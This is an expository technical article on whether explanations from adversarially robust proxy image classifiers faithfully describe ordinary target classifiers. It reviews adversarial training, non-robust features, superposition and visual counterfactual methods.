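# Do explanations from adversarially robust proxy models describe the ordinary models in use?

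## Why robust models are used to explain ordinary ones

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, scores each label on a fixed list, and answers with the highest-scoring label. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through long chains of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, on labelled photographs until the right label usually gets the highest score. Research on explaining these networks relies heavily on two public collections of labelled pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and forklift, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes of very small pictures.

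Nobody writes down the rule a trained network uses to tell a purse from a mailbag, so whoever deploys the network has to work out afterwards what its answers depend on. Because this is hard to do directly, researchers often study a second network instead, a classifier trained so that small deliberate changes to a picture rarely change its answer. This *robust model* is much easier to examine than an *ordinary model*, which is trained in the usual way without this protection. Researchers describe the robust model and treat the description as if it applied to the ordinary one. The robust model is then called the *proxy model*, and the ordinary model they want to explain is the *target model*.

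### Layers, gradients and adversarial examples

Many of the experiments on this question use ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that passes a picture through its layers in order. The penultimate layer, just before the class scores, produces a list of 2,048 numbers, and each class score is a weighted sum of them. Researchers write this list as R(x) for a picture x and call it the picture's representation. Each number is the activation of one unit, which is usually what "neural feature" means in this literature. Because the class scores are weighted sums of the numbers in R(x), a change to the picture can change a score only by changing R(x).

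The input gradient contains one number per pixel value, which gives the rate at which a chosen output would change if that value rose slightly and everything else stayed the same. The output may be a class score or the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Plotting the gradient as an image produces a saliency map. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) describe saliency maps as a form of explanation that is still widely used.

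An attacker can use the same numbers to make adversarial examples, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defined as real inputs with small but intentionally worst-case changes that make the network give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the best-known case, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, which is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reprints this example.

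In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested an ordinary ResNet-50 that labelled 76.13% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.13% when they allowed adversarial perturbations of Euclidean length up to 3, which is the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of length 3 changes each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps. Adversarial examples remain an open problem more than a decade after their discovery, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) counts them among the major failures of machine learning.

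### Adversarial training

The standard defence, and the usual way of making a robust model, is adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training; Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recast the idea as a problem in robust optimisation. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average *worst-case* loss:

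$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. L is the loss for a picture x with true label y under the weights θ. δ is a change to the pixels, and the condition under "max" limits its size to ε, the perturbation size. The maximum is the highest loss that any change within that limit can cause. The expectation, E, averages this worst-case loss over labelled pictures drawn from the data D, and the outer minimum means that training adjusts the weights to reduce that average. Some researchers measure δ by the largest change to any single pixel value instead of by its Euclidean length, so a value of ε can be interpreted only if the measure is known.

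Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with a short search. The search begins at a random point in the ball, steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. Engstrom and colleagues took seven such steps of length 0.5, with ε set to 3, before each update of the weights. This makes training take several times more computation. Their robust ResNet-50 classified 35.16% of the test photographs correctly under the attack that had reduced the ordinary one to 0.13%, but robust training lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs to 57.90%.

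### Readable gradients and readable units

That formula does not reward a network for being easy to understand, so it was a surprise that robust networks are easier to understand than ordinary ones. The evidence comes from two sets of experiments.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the input gradient of the loss for ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a cut-down version of ImageNet, with no processing beyond clipping extreme values and rescaling. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other parts of the object that a person would pick out, while the ordinary networks' gradients looked like static. The team then altered test photographs by following the gradient much further than the ε used in training. With a robust network the altered picture could often pass for a member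 of another class, but with an ordinary network it looked like a noisy copy of the original. They suggested that because people ignore small pixel changes, a network trained to ignore them should end up closer to human vision, but they called the experiments exploratory.

This property is known as *perceptually aligned gradients*. Under the working definition in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019), a model has this property if changing an image step by step along the gradient that raises a chosen class's score makes the image look like that class to people. On an ordinary network, the same steps only add noise. People also use the term more loosely for single gradients that trace recognisable shapes.

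Kaur and colleagues also found perceptually aligned gradients in networks protected by randomized smoothing, which averages a network's scores over many noisy copies of the picture, so the property is not unique to adversarial training. The likeness is limited, though, since the pictures they synthesised for the class "solar dish" contained several overlapping dishes. Not every robust network has the property either. In the experiments in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), networks had aligned gradients when their robustness was moderate, but not when it was weak or excessive. The link also seems to run in both directions, since Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly for aligned gradients and found that they resisted attacks better.

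Engstrom and colleagues moved from gradients to the penultimate layer. In one experiment they took two photographs, x₁ and x₂, and altered the pixels of x₁ until its representation matched that of x₂ as nearly as possible:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta}\; \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

Researchers call this representation inversion, because it tries to recover a picture from the numbers a network computes for it. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the match was easy to reach, but the altered picture still looked like x₁. Two pictures no person would confuse therefore had almost the same numbers at the point where the network computes its class scores. On the robust ResNet-50, the altered picture came to resemble x₂, whether it started from different photographs or from pure noise, and even when x₂ belonged to a class absent from training.

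Adversarial training is meant to keep a network's output steady under small changes to the input, but this effect extends well beyond the changes that training covers. Engstrom and colleagues capped how far x₁ could move. The ordinary network's representation matched the target within a short distance, while the robust network's did not come close until the cap was far larger than the ε used in its training.

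In the other experiment they chose a single unit, started from a photograph or from noise, and changed the pixels to raise that unit's activation as far as possible. In the robust network, this produced the same recognisable pattern for a given unit whatever the starting picture. The pattern also appeared in the unaltered test photographs that activated the unit most, which is good evidence that it was not an artefact of the optimisation. By stopping the process early, they could add "stripes" or "red limbs" to a photograph without changing the rest. In the ordinary network the activation rose easily, but the resulting picture looked meaningless and often hardly differed from the starting one.

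Earlier researchers had dealt with this problem by steering the optimisation towards natural-looking images, for instance by jittering and rotating the image as it changed. Engstrom and colleagues objected that the units of the penultimate layer still did not correspond to anything a person could name, even in VGG16, the older design whose images they thought best. They also objected that building in a preference for natural-looking images makes it hard to tell which parts of the result come from the network and which from the preference.

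That second complaint also applies to their own remedy, at least when someone uses it to explain ordinary networks. They present robustness as a *prior*, a preference that the designer imposes on which features a network can learn. Moving this preference from the drawing procedure into training makes the pictures faithful to the robust network, but no more faithful to the ordinary one. The grainy picture is accurate, because those pixel changes do drive that unit of the ordinary network, but a person can't use it.

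### Three tools for reading a unit

Researchers usually use three kinds of picture together to find out what a unit responds to. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) describe all three in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* and show why one alone is seldom enough.

The simplest way to show what a unit responds to is a row of *most activating images*, the photographs in a collection that give the unit its highest values. Using real photographs is a strength, but each one contains many things at once. Singla and colleagues show a row of outdoor scenes in which the unit might be responding to sky, water or ground.

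A *heatmap* shows which parts of a photograph contributed most to a unit's value. In a ResNet-50, each unit in the penultimate layer is the average of a small grid of numbers in the layer below, and positions in the grid correspond to places in the photograph. Class activation mapping, or CAM, makes the heatmap by rescaling this grid to run from 0 to 1 and stretching it over the photograph. In the outdoor scenes, the ground contributed most.

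Heatmaps can be ambiguous too. For one unit that responded to monkeys, the bright area fell on the body in one photograph, the tail in another and the face in a third. *Feature visualization*, a procedure from Engstrom and colleagues, helps here by changing an image's pixels until the unit responds strongly. Singla and colleagues start from a real photograph instead of noise and call the result a *feature attack*. They run 500 steps, with a limit on the total change so loose that it hardly restricts it, and this exaggerates whatever the unit responds to. In the monkey pictures, the limbs and tail grew larger, against a green background.

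Heatmaps and the images that most activate a unit can be produced for an ordinary network because they require only its activations. The feature attack works poorly on ordinary networks. Singla and colleagues found that it produced noisy changes a person could barely see. This leaves it unclear what the unit detects, which is much of the practical reason for examining a robust network instead.

### Two different functions

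The ordinary network and its robust proxy are separate functions with separate weights. The ordinary ResNet-50 labels 76.13% of the test photographs correctly and the robust one 57.90%, so the two must give different answers on at least 18% of them.

Using a second model to explain a first is an old technique. People normally fit the second model, called a surrogate, to the first, and it should closely mimic the original. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes comparing the two models' outputs as a common check. A robust proxy learns from the dataset's labels under a different objective and isn't fitted to the target model.

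In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) built simple surrogates for regression networks and found that some closely copied a network's outputs but missed the predictive gains that justified using the network. He concludes that explaining a model's behaviour differs from explaining the structure of the data. A robust proxy carries the opposite risk, because it may describe the data well but the target model poorly.

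One reason to expect the proxy to work is that both networks learned from the same photographs and labels, often with the same architecture, so both could pick up an object that appears in most pictures of a class. But Tsipras and colleagues, whose paper started the practice, argue that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features from ordinary ones. An ordinary network can use patterns that predict the label but do not survive a small adversarial change, and adversarial training removes those patterns. If they are right, a proxy can mislead by pointing to something the ordinary network ignores or by leaving out something it uses.

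Researchers still use robust models to explain ordinary ones. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) builds its explanations with the features of robust networks, and its stated aim is to explain standard models, not robust ones. Singla and colleagues write more cautiously that when the target model is not robust, one can treat whatever the robust model picks out as "attributes of the data", which the target may or may not represent.

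### What a dog collar can show

In the same paper, Singla and colleagues collected the photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 had labelled as Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of hunting dog. In a separate, robust ResNet-50, they found a unit whose heatmaps and feature attacks pointed to dog collars. The ordinary model's labels were wrong for 20.9% of all the collected photographs, and for 31.8% of those where the collar unit had a low activation. This result could be read as a claim about the data, about the ordinary model's reliance on collars, or about the ordinary model's internals.

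The claim about the data is that collars occur in pictures of ridgebacks and that the target makes errors more often when they are missing. Testing this requires labelled photographs, the target's answers, and a check that people looking at the unit's pictures agree it stands for collars. One then sorts the photographs by the unit's activation and compares error rates, preferably on photographs that weren't used to find the unit. The proxy only labels the photographs, much as a person ticking "collar" or "no collar" would, so it doesn't matter that it is a different network from the target.

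It doesn't follow that the ordinary network uses collars. Suppose it answers "ridgeback" for any short-haired brown animal, and some of those animals are deer, which don't wear collars. Nearly all the photographs with collars would then show dogs, so the answer would be right more often for those photographs even though the collar never affected the network's scores. Singla and colleagues call their analysis correlational and leave causal tests to later work.

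The claim about reliance is that collars change the target's output, so testing it requires an intervention. One can remove the collar from a photograph, leave everything else alone, and see whether the target's score for "ridgeback" falls. An edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture serves as a control, since any edit may change the score a little. One can also paint a collar onto another breed, or show the target a collar with no dog in the picture. The proxy is used only to choose what to edit, and the measurements come from the target, so if the score changes, the claim holds regardless of where the idea came from. But these tests can only confirm or reject patterns found through the proxy, so they can't reveal a pattern that the target uses and the proxy lacks.

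The strongest reading, the claim about internals, is that the target, like the proxy, has a unit or a weighted combination of units that responds to collars. Testing this requires recording both networks' activations on the same photographs, looking for something in the target that rises and falls with the proxy's collar unit, and checking that the match holds on photographs not used in the search. The target's answer could depend on collars without such a match, if the information is spread over hundreds of units and mixed with information about leashes and necks. The target could also have a good collar unit whose weight in the ridgeback score is close to zero. Even if two units match closely on natural photographs, they may be responding to different things in them. A further test is to show the target the proxy's feature-attack pictures, which exaggerate collars, and see whether the matching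 unit responds.

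## Experiments that isolate the features robust training discards

The tests of the dog-collar unit cannot reveal a pattern that the target uses and the proxy lacks. To find out whether ordinary networks learn useful patterns that adversarial training removes, researchers have controlled which patterns are present, first in theoretical examples and then in altered photographs.

### Two rules that agree for different reasons

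Tsipras and colleagues invented a classification task simple enough to work by hand. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, one strong feature x₁, and d weak features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The strong feature equals the label most of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero (η) when the label is +1 and slightly below zero (−η) when it is −1.

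Suppose p is 0.95, there are 100 weak features, and η is 0.3. The sign of a single weak feature predicts the label correctly about 62% of the time. Averaging all 100 keeps the mean at 0.3 but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, so the average has the wrong sign only when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean. The sign of the average is therefore correct about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for x₁ alone.

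An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.6 can move each weak feature by 0.6 towards the wrong label. This shifts the centre of the average from 0.3 to −0.3, and the averaging rule is then right about 0.1% of the time. The same attack moves x₁ only from 1 to 0.4, which doesn't change its sign, so the x₁ rule is still right 95% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this conflict. If a classifier errs on a fraction δ of normal examples, this attacker can hold its accuracy to at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on normal examples is at most 19% accurate under attack. More data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself. They also prove that, when the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.4 if there are 100 of them), ordinary training gives a linear classifier more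 than 99% accuracy on normal examples but less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives it accuracy p in both conditions, the same as using x₁ alone.

The averaging rule and the x₁ rule give the same answer on about 95% of examples, since both are usually right. But the averaging rule gives x₁ no weight, so flipping x₁ never changes its answer. Someone who used the x₁ rule as a proxy for the averaging rule would see about 95% agreement and might wrongly report that the averaging rule depends on x₁. High agreement between two classifiers is therefore weak evidence that they use the same features.

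The best available rule is slightly better than the averaging rule and also uses x₁. It adds 60 times the average of the weak features to 2.94 times x₁ (2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05) and takes the sign of the total. x₁ can decide the answer only when the average lies within about 0.05 of zero, which happens in roughly 0.6% of examples. An explanation that named x₁ would be correct for this rule, but it would leave out nearly everything that determines the rule's answers.

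A toy model can only show that such a case is possible. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlated weakly with the label, while the robust one gave those pixels no weight.

### Useful features that do not survive an attack

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, carried this idea over to photographs. They count as a feature any function f that turns a picture into a number, and they define two properties for a task with labels +1 and −1:

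$$\text{useful: }\;\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: }\;\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0$$

A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each picture. A *non-robust feature* in their sense is useful but not robustly useful.

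The toy example fits these definitions, leaving aside a rescaling step that puts features on a common scale. The strong feature x₁ has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which falls to 0.3 after a shift of 0.6. The same shift lowers the usefulness of each weak feature from 0.3 to −0.3, so it then points to the wrong label.

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it remains useful under attack. Ilyas and colleagues therefore expected ordinary networks to use non-robust features wherever photographs contain them. They used trained networks to separate robust from non-robust features because nobody can list the features in a photograph.

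### Filtering photographs through a network

To build their first dataset, Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.5 in Euclidean length, and then used representation inversion. For each training photograph x, they picked another training photograph at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 steps until the robust network's representation of it nearly matched that of x. They gave the new picture x's label. It contains what the robust network encodes about x, and everything else comes from the random starting photograph, which is unrelated to the label.

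They then trained a new network on these filtered pictures, without adversarial examples, and tested it on the normal CIFAR-10 test photographs. As a control, they built a second filtered set using an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

| Training pictures and method | Accuracy, unaltered test photographs | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
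| Original, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Filtered through the robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Filtered through the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Networks trained on either filtered set classified normal photographs fairly well, but only training on the set filtered through the robust network produced any real resistance to attack. Both runs used the same ordinary training, so the difference came from the pictures. The results also held when the new network and the filter network had different architectures, which makes it unlikely that the pictures merely carried a hidden copy of the filter network's weights.

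The team could not directly check the filter's assumption that adjusting the pixels to match one set of features leaves all other features unchanged. Accuracy on unaltered photographs is also a weak measure of how much the discarded patterns contribute. Training on the set filtered through the ordinary network lowered accuracy by nearly eight percentage points, and training on the set filtered through the robust one lowered it by nearly ten, so most of the loss could come from the filtering itself.

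### Learning from photographs with the wrong labels

The second dataset isolates the non-robust patterns instead of removing them. Ilyas and colleagues gave each training photograph a new label, then changed the image by a tiny amount, at most 0.5 in Euclidean length, to make an ordinary classifier predict that label. They chose the new label at random in one version and always used the next class on the list in the other, so that every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog". To a person, the results look like normal photographs with wrong labels.

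They trained a fresh network on each version and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. The network trained with random labels got 63.3% right and the one trained with next-class labels got 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet that groups animals into nine classes, the networks got 87.9% and 64.4% right, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on the original pictures.

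The next-class version is the stronger evidence. A network that learned from the visible content of those pictures would call test cats deer and score close to zero. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned to recognise deer from small changes made to photographs of cats, and the same patterns must occur in photographs of real deer. The network also scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs, so the effect is unlikely to have depended on quirks of the old test set.

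As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the datasets using a robust network to compute the changes. A fresh network trained on the next-class version scored 5.8% on normal test photographs. It scored 65.5% against the shifted labels, where a cat counts as a deer, so it had mostly learned to connect what is visible with the wrong label. A change of length 0.5 is usually too small to alter a robust network's answer, so the pictures contained few hidden patterns for the new label, and the fresh network learned from the animal in the photograph.

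This control exposes a weakness in the random version, which gave 25.2%, well above chance, even when a robust network computed the changes. One likely reason is that a small change can push robust features slightly towards the new label, so a little of what the fresh network learns is robust. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that this leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy. In the next-class version, the visible content consistently points to the wrong class, so leakage is a much less plausible explanation for the 43.7%.

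### What this implies for a robust proxy

These experiments imply that a robust proxy must leave out some of what an ordinary network uses. The small changes alter the ordinary network's answer, so it relies on the patterns they contain. A new network can learn the correct classes from these changes, so at least some of the patterns predict the label in unaltered photographs. Adversarial training teaches the robust network to keep the same answer under changes of this size, so those patterns are of little use to it, and no unit in it is likely to show them clearly.

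Ilyas and colleagues similarly argued that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. They also warned that visualization methods that favour natural-looking pictures hide patterns the model uses. The same six researchers published the readable feature pictures from robust networks the same year, in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*.

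The experiments don't measure how much ordinary networks rely on the non-robust patterns that robust training discards. The 43.7% figure is the accuracy that a new network reached when those patterns were the only helpful ones. An ordinary network learns from photographs that contain both robust and non-robust patterns, and it may combine them in any proportion. Some adversarial examples contain no predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool one network but that another network can't learn to classify from.

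### Fragile details of real objects

A pattern missing from the proxy's explanation matters less if it is a detail of something the explanation does show. Suppose an ordinary network recognises dogs partly by the fine texture of the nose. A tiny change to the pixels can wipe out that texture, so it is a non-robust feature, but it still belongs to the dog. A faint trace left by compressing the dog pictures would also be non-robust, but it would have nothing to do with dogs. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, call patterns like the nose texture *entangled* with robust features, and they tested whether ordinary networks learn them.

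They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with random new labels and small changes to match those labels, so that it should learn only non-robust patterns. They then tested it on photographs filtered through a robust network, a process that should keep only what the robust network encodes. If the non-robust patterns were unrelated to the robust ones, the filter would remove them and the trained network would get about 10% right, the same as random guessing. It got 21.4% to 23.4% right on photographs filtered through networks trained with ε from 1/16 to 1.

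Leakage of robust features could also explain this, so Springer and colleagues repeated the test with fixed wrong labels, as in the next-class dataset. With these labels, robust features push the network towards wrong answers, and the researchers argue that any score above chance must come from entangled patterns. Scores were only 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10. They were 21.8% to 24.4% on nine grouped classes of ImageNet, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, where chance is 11.1%.

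The CIFAR-10 result is very weak evidence. The ImageNet result is stronger, and it didn't weaken when Springer and colleagues used more robust networks as filters. If the scores came from non-robust patterns passing through a weak filter, they should have fallen as the filter got stronger. Still, the pictures were small, the network was a twenty-layer ResNet, and the size of these effects varies between laboratories. On normal CIFAR-10 test photographs, Springer and colleagues' network trained with fixed wrong labels scored 21.9%, half of what Ilyas and colleagues got with a similar method.

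If some of what the proxy lacks is entangled in this way, its explanation may identify the right object but the wrong property. The proxy's heatmap would correctly cover the dog's face, but its feature attack would exaggerate the face's shape. Someone who then tested the target by altering that shape while keeping the texture might find no effect and wrongly conclude that the target doesn't use the face.

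The same paper also contains evidence in the proxy's favour. Springer and colleagues tested an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs filtered through a robust network with ε = 1/2. It labelled 69.2% of them correctly, compared with 94.1% of the unaltered photographs. The ordinary network can therefore often recognise the class from the features the robust network encodes, although it may rely on them less when others are available.

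### Shortcuts that depend on how the network learned

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that non-robust patterns should be called features. They compare these patterns to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training pictures so that a network learns to connect it with a label. The mark helps that classifier predict the label but has nothing to do with the object. They propose that a real feature should help networks learn under several training methods, including some that use no labels.

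Following the method of Ilyas and colleagues, they made one dataset containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each by three methods without labels:

- contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar representations to altered copies of one picture;
- masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches;
- diffusion, which teaches it to restore pictures from noise.

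To see how much each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its representations. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with normal photographs, so a score of 1 would mean that no accuracy had been lost.

With contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.79 and the non-robust features 0.43. The gap was wider with diffusion on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, where the robust features scored 0.86 and the non-robust features 0.14. When a network learned from Tiny-ImageNet's labels instead, the non-robust features scored much higher, at 0.65, and the robust features scored 0.88.

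Part of the gap may come from how Li and colleagues built the pictures. The examples they print started from random noise instead of other photographs. When Ilyas and colleagues tried this, the accuracy of a network trained on non-robust pictures fell from 87.68% to 45.60%. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of picture worked fairly well for learning from labels and very badly for diffusion.

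Li and colleagues also dispute the original result for the robust dataset. They report that networks trained on it without labels showed almost no resistance to AutoAttack, a strong and widely used set of attacks. Even networks trained on it with labels had limited resistance to attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change. Training on photographs filtered through a robust network may therefore give much less protection than the earlier figures suggested.

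This makes little difference to the case against proxies. The ordinary ResNet-50s that researchers explain with robust models learned from labels, and non-robust patterns do help under that kind of training. The network uses these patterns whether or not they are called shortcuts, and anyone who checks a classifier for hidden faults will want to know about its shortcuts most of all.

### Features packed too closely together

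One explanation for adversarial examples is that photographs contain fragile patterns. A newer one concerns how networks store what they have learned. A layer with 2,048 units has room for only 2,048 features if their directions are all at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most pictures, though, a network can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call *superposition*. One feature can then slightly activate others, but this rarely matters on normal pictures because few features are active at once.

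An attacker can exploit small overlaps between feature directions. Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 400 other features. Raising each of those by only 0.025 raises the dog reading by 400 × 0.1 × 0.025 = 1. The whole change has a Euclidean length of 0.5, whereas raising the dog feature directly by the same amount would take a change of length 1. The smaller change would look like noise to a person because it slightly raises 400 unrelated features.

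Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on very small networks, where they could measure superposition exactly. Each network had to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis controlled how many features the network packed into each dimension by changing how often features were absent. Networks with more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, except where features lined up in opposite pairs.

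They then trained the same kinds of network on an equal mix of normal and adversarial examples. At a given rate of absent features, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some robust networks were harder to attack than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

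Nobody can count the features in a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They took ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with ε of 0, 1, 3 and 5 and trained a *sparse autoencoder* on the activations of each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations by adding a few directions from a large learned set. With the number of directions fixed, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis infer that those networks have less superposition.

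That inference is weaker than the result for small networks, because activations that vary in fewer ways are easier to rebuild even if the network packs its features just as tightly. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another change that would lower the error, but they acknowledge that their measures are indirect and that they can't alter superposition in a real network to test its effect. A second result fits their account. In the last stage of ResNet-18, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by slightly activating many features at once.

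Gorton and Lewis suggest a different reading of the relabelling experiment, in which a new network can learn from adversarial changes because the changes contain mixtures of useful features that overlap in the network that produced them. If they are right, the proxy would still leave features out, because a network that packs fewer features into the same space has to drop some. But the dropped features could be as meaningful as "floppy ears", and seem like noise only because the ordinary network stores them on top of many others. Better tools for separating overlapping features might then explain the ordinary network directly, which would reduce the need for a proxy.

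### How many pictures a network accepts as a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli compare ordinary and robust networks without dividing what they learn into features. For each class they consider the set of all possible pictures to which a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence, and they call this set the class's *perceptual manifold*. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over, using the variance λⱼ along each principal direction j:

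$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, this number is k.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. For an ordinary network with 94.78% test accuracy, the samples of a class spread over about 3,060 dimensions, while natural photographs of one class spread over about 10. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had smaller spreads, but even the most robust stayed at around 250. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the samples of a class spread over more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while natural photographs of a class spread over about 20.

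Salvatore and his co-authors argue that this explains adversarial examples. If a network's "cat" region extends in almost every direction, every picture of a dog lies close to some picture that the network classifies as a cat. They also object to the account based on non-robust features, arguing that robust training wouldn't shrink the whole region so drastically if it only taught a network to ignore certain patterns. The objection has some force, since changing the amount of an ignored pattern doesn't change the network's classification, which should make the region larger, if anything.

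The 3,060 figure, however, largely reflects the known fact that tiny changes fool ordinary networks. The formula measures how evenly the sampled pictures spread out. The region itself strictly has all 3,072 dimensions, because confidence in these networks changes continuously with the pixels, so a small enough change to any picture in the region leaves the confidence above 90%. The samples begin as random noise, which already spreads over nearly every dimension, and an ordinary network needs only a tiny change to become confident, so the final pictures are almost the same noise. The smaller number for robust networks is more informative, because reaching 90% confidence there requires large changes along a limited set of directions.

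Most of the robust networks' samples still looked like noise to people. Recognisable animals appeared only in samples from the most robust networks, and only for the classes that spread over the fewest dimensions. One network correctly classified 71.07% of test photographs under attack, and its samples included a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from classes that spread over 140, 133 and 80 dimensions. Another network, which correctly classified 43.21% under attack, produced nothing a person could recognise. A researcher who uses a robust network as a proxy therefore can't assume that every image it classifies as a dog will look like one.

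A robust and an ordinary network often give the same answer on ordinary photographs, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* found very large differences between them on pictures that no camera would take. A feature attack on a robust proxy produces such pictures, so the ordinary network may respond to an exaggerated collar quite differently from the proxy.

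## Counterfactual images for an ordinary classifier, steered by a robust one

A feature attack on a robust proxy does not use the ordinary network, but the search for a *visual counterfactual* uses it to score every picture. A visual counterfactual is the smallest meaningful change to a picture that makes a classifier give it a different label. For a photograph of a horse, the counterfactual for "zebra" might add stripes to the animal and leave the field unchanged, which would suggest that the classifier uses stripes to tell horses from zebras.

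Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell wrote down the usual formulation in 2017. For a picture x* and a wanted label y′, the counterfactual is the picture x that solves

$$\min_x\; r(x^*,x)+\lambda\,\ell(f(x),y')$$

Here r is the distance between two pictures, f is the classifier, ℓ is a loss that is small when f answers y′, and λ sets the balance between them. The formula doesn't require the change to mean anything to a person, so an adversarial example can solve it too. With an ordinary network, an adversarial example usually gives a lower value than a meaningful change does. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values. If changing each value by one brightness step in the right direction adds only 0.0001 to the "zebra" score, changing all of them adds nearly 20, and the result looks like the original photograph under faint static. The ordinary network's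 gradient points towards this kind of change.

In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) set three conditions for a counterfactual image. The classifier must give it the new label with high confidence, it must look natural, and it must differ from the original only as much as the new class requires. Some earlier methods met these conditions only for robust networks. Their method works for any ImageNet classifier by adding a robust network as a helper.

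### Steering a diffusion model with two classifiers

Their method, DVCE, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. Its training material consists of clean pictures x₀ mixed with random noise ε:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

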